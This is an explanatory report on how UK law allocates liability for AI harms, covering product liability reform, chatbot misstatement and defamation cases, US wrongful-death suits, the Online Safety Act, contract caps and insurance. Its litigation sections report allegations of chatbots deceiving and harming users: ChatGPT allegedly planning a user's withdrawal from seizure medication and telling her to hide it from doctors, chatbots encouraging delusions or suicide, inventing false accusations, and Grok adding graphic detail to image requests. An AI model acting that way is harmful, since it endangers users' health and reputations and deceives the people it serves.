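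| What if there is a one-in-three chance that the defect caused the miss? | The patient receives nothing | The patient may receive something through risk-sharing |
| What if the harm appears 12 years after supply? | Too late | In time if the harm is latent |

The radiologist also missed the tumour on the scan, but that would not protect the developer, because the Act applies to damage caused "wholly or partly" by a defect. *The Consumer Protection (Northern Ireland) Order 1987* has the same wording. The patient could recover the full amount from the developer, which could then ask the court to make the trust contribute.

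The proposals would also help a trust that had already paid the patient and wanted a contribution from the tool's developer. At present the trust would probably have to prove that the developer had been negligent. If the tool counted as a product, the trust would only have to prove a defect. Under the new rules, developers may pay most often through claims like these, because a large NHS body can afford experts and may have seen the same fault in many patients.

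A new Act would probably not help this patient if the scan has already happened. The 1987 Act did not apply to products that their producers had supplied before it came into force, and Parliament would probably limit a new Act in the same way.

### The EU directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the Law Commission's key proposals, it treats software and AI systems as products, lets people claim compensation for lost private data and allows up to 25 years to claim for latent injuries. Its rules on evidence are more detailed than those in the Law Commission's key proposals.

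A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned. According to the Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the court also presumes that a defect caused the claimant's damage if the claimant proves the defect and the damage is of the kind it would be expected to cause.

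This presumption might not help the patient with the one-in-three chance. A court would presume causation because a missed tumour is what one would expect from a defective scan tool. But the developer could respond with the same statistics, which show that a sound tool would probably have missed the tumour too. The presumption is much more useful when nobody has reliable figures, because the developer then bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

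If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive also lets a claimant succeed by showing that a defect or causal link is "likely". This helps in countries where judges normally require near certainty. UK courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the rule would add little in Northern Ireland unless judges there interpreted "likely" as a lower standard.

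The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 at the same time as the new product rules, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. Governments and industry could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone in the EU who suffers pure economic loss because of a careless AI developer must therefore still rely on national law, much like a claimant in England.

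### Will Northern Ireland be ready?

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly could have tried to stop the new directive from applying in Northern Ireland through the Stormont Brake, which lets 30 of them object to a replacement EU law. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* records that the Speaker received no notification of an objection. The scrutiny committee, whose public survey received no responses, had found that the directive differed significantly from the old one but would not have a lasting negative effect on everyday life.

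Ministers still had to write the directive into Northern Ireland law by 9 December 2026. In *Products*, a written answer to an MP on 1 June, Bryant (2026) said the government was working on this with the authorities in Belfast.

If the regulations came late, a patient in Belfast might not be able to rely on the EU directive directly against a developer, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a government turns it into national law. A judge would have to interpret the existing 1987 order in line with the directive as far as possible, but might conclude that "goods" cannot be read to include downloaded software.

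### Objections from industry and from claimants

Businesses worry that the UK will copy the EU too closely. Freshfields argues that the EU went far beyond extending the rules to software and rebalanced them in favour of "claimants and their lawyers". CMS expects the EU directive to lead to more claims and higher insurance premiums, and thinks consumers will probably bear some of the cost through higher prices.

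Nobody seems to have measured that cost. The government told the scrutiny committee that substantial financial implications were unlikely and that it had no evidence of an effect on consumer choice. The committee asked the Assembly's researchers what the directive would cost businesses in Great Britain that sell to Northern Ireland, but they could not provide the research. CMS suggests the UK could wait to see how the directive works in 2027, and waiting would fit the Law Commission's timetable fairly well.

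Cost is also a weaker objection to including software than to the new presumptions. A company that sells a robot is already strictly liable for the robot's software, and there seems to be little reason to exempt a company that sells the same software as a download. The presumptions are more likely to make a company pay for harm it did not cause. The Commission has tried to limit this risk by reserving them for exceptional cases and allowing the company to rebut them.

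Claimants have the opposite concern, that "exceptional" will be too strict a test. Modern AI systems are normally opaque, so a judge might decide that the resulting difficulty is common to nearly every AI claim and therefore not exceptional. The presumption would then rarely apply to the products that made it necessary. The Commission could avoid this by saying in its final report that opacity may qualify even when it is typical of the technology. Claimants should still have to show that they made a reasonable attempt to test the system, since many problems of proof disappear once an expert has access to it.

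The Commission's proposals on software, data and time limits would all make it easier to claim. If Parliament adopted them, a developer that now sells a downloadable tool with almost no exposure under the Act would be open to claims over the tool's safety for up to 25 years. Claimants may still suspect that the review leans towards industry, because its terms of reference make promoting innovation a consideration, as Freshfields notes with approval. The decision to keep the development risks defence supports that suspicion to some extent.

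## Who answers for what a chatbot says?

The Law Commission's key proposals do not cover pure economic loss, so they would not help someone who loses money because a chatbot gave a wrong answer. They do not cover damage to reputation either. For both kinds of harm, claimants must rely on older rules about false statements, which judges developed for people who speak and write. If a chatbot's answer harms someone's mental or physical health, the ordinary rules of negligence apply.

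### Whose statement is it?

Someone who carelessly makes a false statement can be liable for negligent misstatement if they took responsibility for its accuracy and the claimant reasonably relied on it. The leading case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for a client that could not pay its bills. The House of Lords said a bank could owe a duty of care in these circumstances, but the agency's claim failed because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

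A chatbot cannot owe a duty, so the claimant must show that a person or company made the statement, authorised it or adopted it as their own. Enyo Law notes that no English authority settles whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. The taskforce expects courts to decide that it can where a business presents a chatbot as speaking for the business. The reason, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, is that a business may imply that it approves everything on its website, including the chatbot.

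The claimant must also prove carelessness. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce would look for it in the decisions that allowed the false answer, such as how the company designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. A shop that never checked its chatbot against its own refund policy would probably be careless, but one that tested thoroughly and still got one bizarre answer might not be.

Claims against the model's developer are usually weak. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the people who use the chatbot, so a customer misled by a bank's chatbot would sue the bank. Most consumers in YouGov's 17-market survey also hold the business primarily responsible.

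People who consult a general-purpose chatbot directly are in a weaker position. Suppose a freelancer asks one when a tax return is due, gets the wrong date and has to pay a penalty. The developer presents the answer as AI output and warns that it may be wrong, so a court would probably not treat the answer as the developer's own statement. The developer may still make implied claims about the chatbot's testing or accuracy. If it had advertised the chatbot as reliable on tax, the freelancer would have a much better case.

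### A refund from Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false answer is a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

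The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

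An English judge could follow the reasoning in Moffatt but would not have to, and that reasoning is limited. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In an email to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims of this kind may be impractical to litigate, which would leave the question open in England for some time.

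The damages are one of the weaker points. Damages should put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt said they would not have flown at short notice if they had known they would have to pay full price. If so, they lost little, because the flights were worth roughly what they had paid. The award makes more sense if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to ask for the cheaper fare before flying.

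A customer in England might have easier routes. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement leads someone to make a contract with it must pay for the loss unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, writes that the traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. The lack of a human mind could hurt the business here, because it would struggle to prove that it believed an answer none of its staff had read. For services, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 goes further and makes what a trader tells a consumer about the service a term of the contract, if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. The customer could then claim the promised discount without proving carelessness.

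### What a disclaimer can do

*Hedley Byrne* shows that a disclaimer can defeat a claim. The taskforce thinks a company is less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's answers if it makes clear that AI generates them and nobody reviews them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise businesses to add that the chatbot's views are not their own.

But consumers can challenge an unfair disclaimer. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer relied on the valuation. The chimney later collapsed. The surveyor had disclaimed responsibility, but the House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable, partly because buyers of modest homes could not easily afford a second survey. An airline that invites customers to ask its chatbot about fares, then tells them in small print to check every answer, might face a similar objection. A business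 cannot use a disclaimer to exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes, though a clear warning may help it show that it took reasonable care.

### Why deceit needs a human mind

Deceit is more serious than negligent misstatement. The claimant must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, did not believe it or did not care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to act on it. A claimant who proves this can recover even unforeseeable losses that result directly from the deceit, and the defendant cannot reduce the damages by blaming the claimant for being gullible.

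The law does not treat an AI system as having knowledge or intention, so the claimant needs to find a dishonest human. According to A&O Shearman, that person need not have read the particular message but must have been sufficiently involved in the chatbot's objectives, limits or deployment. A hotel manager who instructs a chatbot to tell every customer that only two rooms are left would qualify. If the manager only told it to sell as many rooms as possible, and it invented the shortage, the claimant would have to show that the manager knew or did not care, which would be difficult at first but much easier after a hundred complaints.

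### Who publishes a chatbot's words?

In defamation, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and the defendant has the burden of proving that the statement was true. A company that counts as the publisher of a chatbot's words is therefore at much greater legal risk than one facing a negligence claim.

The taskforce changed its test for who counts as the publisher. According to Mishcon de Reya, the draft distinguished primary publishers, who create a statement, from secondary publishers, who pass on someone else's. This made it hard to classify a developer whose system had produced the words autonomously. Under the final Legal Statement, the test is whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to meet this test if its staff review the output before publication, or if it uses AI to publish to the public as part of its business.

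A news site that posts AI-written articles would therefore be a publisher whether or not an editor read them. It is less clear whether a developer that has only licensed its foundation model would be one. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that it could be if it had enough practical ability to stop further publication. This idea has an old precedent in *Byrne v Deane* (1937), where the Court of Appeal held that the owners of a golf club had published a verse someone else had put up on its wall, because they could have taken it down. The claimant lost on other grounds. A developer that could block false claims about a named person, but ignored that person's complaint, would be in a similar position.

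Two defences protect companies that carry other people's words, but neither suits a chatbot:

- Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects someone who is not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to think they were contributing to a defamatory one. This works for a printer or an internet provider, because somebody else wrote the text. Nobody wrote the chatbot's answer, so a court might treat the company behind it as the author.
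- Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a website operator that did not post the statement itself. To keep the defence after a complaint, the operator may have to contact the person who did. An AI-generated answer may have no such person.

Without these defences, a chatbot company would be more exposed to liability than a social network that hosts a user's lie. This seems reasonable, because the network did not generate the lie.

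### Defamation claims so far

English courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to language models. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (November 2025) described the law as untested, and Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) still treats the publisher's identity as an open question.

The American case that Tedone discusses began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about guns. ChatGPT's answer falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons. The journalist had seen repeated warnings and could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not prove any recoverable loss.

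Only some of this would help OpenAI in England. Walters would not have to prove fault, but he would have to show that the statement had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation. That would be very hard because the only reader realised it was false. Scotland also requires serious harm, but Northern Ireland does not. Tedone adds that the first reason may become less convincing as people trust AI more, regardless of the warnings.

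Other claimants have done better. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue his claim that Google's chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge declined to dismiss even that theory before seeing the evidence. Starbuck had earlier dropped a similar case against Meta.

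The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the facts best suited to English law. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company complains that Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers cancelled contracts, which is good evidence of the serious financial loss that a business must show in England. The company is seeking more than $100 million. The claim went back to a state court in January 2026 without a decision on liability. A German court in Munich has held Google directly liable for false claims in an AI Overview, and the Russian state broadcaster RT reported in June 2026 that Google planned to appeal.

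### A British claim over fake images

The first major British test is about privacy rather than defamation. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing the company behind the chatbot Grok, formerly called xAI and now SpaceXSI, after users generated sexualised images of her. Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI?* says it is believed to be the first claim in English law over intimate deepfakes made without consent. Asato alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, and wants the court to order technical measures to stop Grok from producing such images of her.

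Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's defence, dated 29 October. SpaceXSI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It argues that the others could not breach her privacy because sensible viewers would recognise them as fictitious, and that users, not the company, decided what to request. Asato replies that the company has admitted rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls.

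The argument that an image is obviously fake has worked in defamation. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a newspaper printed pictures of two soap actors' faces on the bodies of pornographic models, and the actors lost because the article made clear that the pictures were fake. The argument is weaker in a privacy claim, because a person can feel violated by a sexual image that nobody believes is real. Asato's point about the rewritten requests could matter beyond her own case. If she is right, the company did more than supply a tool, and comparing a developer to a knife manufacturer is much less apt.

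### American lawsuits over deaths and injuries

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Their central allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

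Individuals have brought more than a dozen further claims against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports a claim by the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy. They allege that before her death, ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'* (2026) describes a Florida pastor who survived a life-threatening condition and blames ChatGPT's religious medical advice for delaying his treatment.

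Google faces a similar claim from the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to its Gemini chatbot. Google says Gemini told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. OpenAI gave much the same answer in *Raine*. Even if these replies are true, they may not be a complete defence, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. None of the cases had gone to trial when The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* appeared in July 2026.

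Britain has no state attorneys general. The closest equivalent to the states' claims would be action by the Competition and Markets Authority, which can fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

### Would an injured user win in England?

A British family in the Wans' position would first have to establish a duty of care. The best precedent may be *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the trust owed him a duty to take reasonable care not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause injury.

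A court might find that a chatbot company owes its users a duty of care. The company would argue that it is not a hospital and does not accept patients, but it deals directly with users, and after so many lawsuits it could hardly call dangerous medical advice unforeseeable. The court might still reduce the damages of an adult who ignored a doctor's instructions.

If the injury is purely mental, the claimant must prove a recognised psychiatric illness. Psychosis and severe depression count, but distress, loneliness and an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot do not. The Law Commission's proposed framework for psychiatric harm might change this for product liability. Causation would also be difficult to prove, because the illness itself may lead someone to talk to a chatbot for hours. Psychiatrists would have to say whether the conversations caused the illness or made it worse. They would have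 a full written record of the conversations if the user or the company had kept it.

After a user's suicide, the company might argue that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation. English courts have rejected this argument in two kinds of case. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2000), a prisoner known to be a suicide risk hanged himself in a police cell. The House of Lords held the police liable because they had a duty to prevent his suicide, but halved the damages because he was partly responsible. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after an accident that was his employer's fault, and killed himself almost six years later. The employer was liable for his death because the accident had caused the depression.

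*Corr* would help a family that could prove the chatbot had made the user ill. *Reeves* is harder to apply, because a chatbot company does not have its users in custody. The difference matters most when the user was already suicidal. Encouraging suicide is a harmful act, but failing to dissuade the user is an omission, and English law rarely makes people liable for failing to rescue someone. A company that marketed its chatbot as emotional support would find it harder to rely on that rule.

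Even a successful claim over a death might be worth little. In England and Wales, relatives can recover lost financial support, but the award for bereavement is a fixed sum of roughly £15,000. Parents can receive it only if their child was under 18 and unmarried. If an adult with no dependants died, the family might recover little beyond funeral costs and compensation for any suffering before death. Scottish courts set awards for relatives' grief case by case, and these can be considerably higher.

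### What the Online Safety Act adds

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children from other harmful material. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, even if its conversations are risky.

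This gap affected the investigation into Grok. Ofcom investigated the social network X in early 2026 but decided not to investigate the company that provided the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers power to close the gap.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation, running until 26 January 2027, on how to use that power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers want views only on how to close the gap. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the new rules could also apply to image generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies that failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content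 could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The proposals concern illegal content, which includes messages that encourage suicide. Bad advice about epilepsy medication is not usually illegal, so the new duties might not have applied to the conversations in the Wan case.

The Act also does not expressly let victims sue a company that breaks its safety duties. English courts sometimes infer such a right from a statute, but they are reluctant to do so when Parliament has given enforcement to a regulator. Data protection law does expressly entitle people to compensation, which is one reason it is useful to Asato. A bereaved family could use an Ofcom finding as evidence that the company had been careless, but it would still have to prove the duty of care and causation.

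## How do contracts and insurance decide who finally pays?

The company that a victim sues may not end up bearing the loss. It can often recover part of the compensation from other companies in the supply chain, though the contracts between them may limit how much. Its insurer may pay some or all of the rest.

### From the patient to the model's developer

Suppose a court orders the NHS trust to pay £400,000 to the patient whose tumour was missed (the sums in this example are invented). Even if the application developer is equally responsible, the patient can collect the full amount from the trust, because each party liable for the same damage is normally liable for all of it.

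The trust can then claim contribution from the application developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court decides what share is "just and equitable", given each party's responsibility for the damage. If it considers the two equally responsible, the developer must pay the trust £200,000.

The application developer probably can't claim contribution from the foundation model developer, even if it blames the underlying model. The 1978 Act applies only to parties that are liable to the patient, and the foundation model developer probably owed the patient no duty of care. The application developer must therefore rely on its contract for the model. If that contract caps the foundation model developer's liability at £20,000, the application developer recovers £20,000 and bears the other £180,000.

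A court might not choose an equal split. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports a Court of Appeal decision that factors which did not help cause the damage should play only a limited role in dividing liability. If a radiologist approved the result without looking at the scan, the trust's share would increase. If nobody at the trust was careless, and it was liable only because of its non-delegable duty, the court could order the developer to reimburse the full £400,000. The trust's contract with the developer may also limit contribution, which the 1978 Act allows.

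| Situation | NHS trust bears | Application developer bears | Foundation model developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal responsibility | £200,000 | £180,000 | £20,000 |
| Trust not at fault, developer reimburses it in full | £0 | £380,000 | £20,000 |
| Equal responsibility, but the trust's contract caps its claim at £50,000 | £350,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 |

The trust can settle with the patient in good faith, without first fighting the claim in court, and then claim contribution, normally within two years. Companies in other industries do this regularly. In a judgment published by The National Archives, a worker fixing plasterboard on a building site fell through a hole in the floor. The firm that had engaged him settled his claim, then sought a contribution from the main contractor's insurers. The trial judge found the worker 20% responsible and divided the rest equally between the two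 firms.

A right to contribution is worth little if the other company has no money. If the application developer had gone out of business without insurance, the trust would bear almost the whole £400,000. The 1978 Act also covers Northern Ireland, and Scotland has a similar rule in a 1940 Act.

### Warranties, indemnities, exclusions and caps

Companies in the supply chain use a few standard kinds of contract term to divide the risk.

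| Term | What it does | Example for the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises that something is true or will meet a standard | The tool will find at least 94% of tumours in an agreed test |
| Indemnity | Promises to reimburse a particular kind of loss | The developer will repay what the trust pays to patients because of the tool's errors |
| Exclusion | Removes liability for a particular kind of loss | The developer is not liable for lost income |
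| Cap | Sets a maximum amount | The developer will pay no more than the fees from the past 12 months |

A foundation model developer understandably might want to cap its liability. If it earns £20,000 a year from the scan tool's maker, a claim by one injured patient could cost it twenty years' fees, and it has no control over how hospitals use the tool. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) expects such developers to exclude liability for particular deployments and make the deployer responsible for testing and oversight. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* advises companies in the supply chain to allocate risk clearly in their contracts and to treat negligence claims against one another as a fallback.

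The application developer can end up in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". The hospital may insist on a generous indemnity while the foundation model developer refuses to give one, leaving the application developer to cover the difference. A small developer that sells to a large hospital group and buys from one of the world's biggest technology companies may have little influence over either contract.

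Contracts matter even more when the loss is purely financial. Clyde & Co imagine a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a product. The retailer would struggle to sue anyone in negligence for lost sales, so a contract term excluding lost profits could leave it with nothing. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* warns that a business which uses an off-the-shelf product for critical decisions may seem to blame for its own loss. A bespoke system is more likely to come with negotiated performance levels.

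One company's cap can also increase what another company pays. Suppose a clinic loses £300,000 because of mistakes by its software supplier and its IT consultant, and each would otherwise be liable for the whole loss. The clinic's contract with the supplier caps the supplier's liability at £50,000, but its contract with the consultant has no cap, so it sues the consultant for the full £300,000. Under the 1978 Act, the consultant can recover no more from the supplier than the clinic could, so the consultant bears at least £250,000 even if the supplier was mostly to blame.

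### Why a cap does not bind the patient

A contract can impose obligations only on the people who agree to it. The patient never agreed to the £20,000 cap, or to any limit in the trust's contract, so those terms cannot reduce the £400,000 and affect only which company pays it.

A hospital cannot use a sign in the waiting room to disclaim liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bans such disclaimers in notices as well as contracts, and it treats public authorities as businesses.

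Despite this ban, the companies that developed the scan tool can probably agree how to divide an injured patient's damages between them, including by capping what they owe each other. In *Thompson v Lohan* (1987), a careless excavator driver killed a man at a quarry. The driver's employer had hired out both the driver and the machine, under a contract that made the hirer responsible for the driver's mistakes. The Court of Appeal held that the employer could still pass on the cost, because the ban protects victims and the man's widow had a full claim whichever company paid in the end.

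### When a court will reject a cap

For other kinds of loss, a business can restrict its liability for negligence only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies when a company limits its liability for breaking a contract made on its own standard terms. The company relying on the term must prove that it was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the term caps liability, the court considers the resources the company could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance.

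The *St Albans* case shows how a customer can defeat a cap on a supplier's liability. Faulty software from ICL overestimated the council's population, so the council set a local tax too low. The trial judge put the loss at £1.3 million, but the contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The courts held that the cap was unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance and could not justify such a low figure.

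However, courts may hold customers with more bargaining power to the terms they signed. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a software system that had cost it roughly £100,000. The Court of Appeal upheld terms that excluded indirect losses and limited other claims to the price paid, reasoning that experienced businesses with similar bargaining power are usually the best judges of what is fair. Meghan Higgins, a disputes lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, thinks this deference to what businesses agree may be "difficult to reconcile with the realities of AI", because customers often cannot understand the risk they are accepting.

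The scan tool's developer could argue that its position is closer to the council's. It signed a much larger company's standard terms, and the cap was tiny compared with the harm a medical error can do. The foundation model developer would reply that its price was low because it had not agreed to insure hospitals. Much might depend on whether it had offered a higher cap for a higher fee.

The 1977 Act may not apply if the foundation model developer is in California. Its main controls do not cover a contract that is governed by English law only because the parties chose it. Without that choice, Californian law might well govern the contract. A clause choosing English law could therefore give the British company less protection than it expects.

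### Who has the power to negotiate?

The taskforce's view that contracts will settle most disputes assumes that companies can negotiate those contracts. Whittaker points out that what happens in practice is a separate issue. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Risky Business* examines that issue.

In 2024, the Conservative government reported early findings from a review of liability. It said businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand or mitigate, because those risks arose while someone else was training the model. It thought this might be discouraging businesses from adopting AI. Just under a third of respondents to the government's consultation on AI regulation wanted it to clarify liability, but they did not agree on who should be liable.

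That government lost power a few months later, and no general law on AI liability has followed. The Law Commission's proposals would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, but they would not stop companies from shifting the cost to one another by contract. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that powerful developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often weaker and less able to prevent harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's recommendations would place due diligence duties on both developers and deployers. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety.

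A large customer such as a bank can negotiate better terms with its supplier, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms or find another supplier. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use 'requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation'* advises banks and insurers to consider demanding "enhanced" liability terms from suppliers that use AI. But Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) finds that many businesses still buy AI agents under contracts written for predictable software, which often leave the customer bearing the risk of what the agent does.

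### What consumers can insist on

Consumers get stronger protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. Digital content they pay for, such as an app, must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The seller cannot exclude these rights. If the content does not meet these standards, the consumer can ask for a repair or replacement and, if that fails, a partial or full refund.

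The Act also protects consumers when digital content damages their device or other data. If a faulty AI assistant wiped someone's family photographs, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the assistant's supplier would have to repair the damage or pay compensation. This right can apply even if the assistant was free, as long as there was a contract. The rights about quality generally do not apply to free products, so they may not help someone who uses the free version of a chatbot.

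The Act is less clear about a paid chatbot that generates answers on the company's own computers. If the answers count as digital content, they must be of satisfactory quality, however careful the company was. If the chatbot counts as a service, the company only has to use reasonable care and skill in providing it. A customer who received one dangerous answer from a well-tested chatbot might therefore win a claim under the first rule but lose it under the second.

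Any other term that limits the company's liability must be fair, which means it must not, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The ban on excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence also applies to consumer contracts. Laytons' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and legal liability* argues that contract law still lacks sufficient mandatory protection for consumers of AI. This criticism seems too harsh for paid apps but justified for free chatbots, which millions of people consult on important matters.

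### Who insures the loss?

The trust's £200,000 would probably come from a shared scheme for clinical negligence claims rather than directly from its own budget. NHS Resolution runs the scheme and NHS trusts in England pay into it, so the cost falls on the health service as a whole. The application developer would claim on its commercial insurance. An insurer that has paid out can usually take over its customer's claims against other companies, so the real parties to a dispute over contribution are often the insurers.

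No UK law requires AI developers in general to buy insurance for the harm their systems cause. Employers must insure against injuries to their staff, and drivers against injuries to others, and special rules apply to self-driving vehicles. Other businesses may have professional indemnity, product liability or cyber insurance, but many of these policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided American market in which most insurers' policies do not mention AI and disputes over claims are likely.

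A policy that doesn't mention AI may help the customer at first, because professional negligence cover does not normally lapse just because the professional used AI. But this silence also encourages insurers to add exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that businesses will use less AI if they cannot insure it. British insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks, and from 2020 Lloyd's of London began requiring its members to state whether their policies covered such attacks.

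Insurers cannot always exclude claims involving AI. Solicitors in England and Wales, for example, must have insurance that meets their regulator's minimum terms, so their insurers cannot simply exclude negligent work done with AI. A business without such protection should tell its insurer how it uses AI. If it fails to disclose something important, and the insurer would have charged twice the premium had it known, the insurer may be entitled to pay only half the claim.

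### Why insurers find AI hard to price

Insurance companies usually estimate future claims from past ones, but AI has produced few claims so far and the systems keep changing. Insurers are even more concerned that a single fault could harm many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not one AI failure that caused thousands of losses.

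Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance every year of a £400,000 claim over a scan tool. If the hospitals use unrelated tools, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing £4 million, and will rarely face more than twenty. If they all use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that leads to a claim against every hospital, the average cost is still £4 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it owes £400 million. It must therefore hold far more money in reserve or buy cover from other insurers, and it will pass that cost on to its customers.

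Insurers and their customers may also disagree about whether many claims from one defect count as one event or several, which Clyde & Co expect to be difficult to decide. For example, under a policy that covers up to £1 million per event, ten claims of £400,000 would be paid in full as separate events, but the insurer would pay only £1 million of the £4 million total if they counted as one.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses the tool beforehand so that it can compare later performance with an agreed standard. The policy might cover claims over a scan tool whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It might not cover claims over a tool that had always missed 5% of tumours, even though the patients with those tumours could suffer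 just as badly. According to IPI Academy's *AI is in almost every client conversation*, no single policy seems to cover every legal liability that using AI can create.

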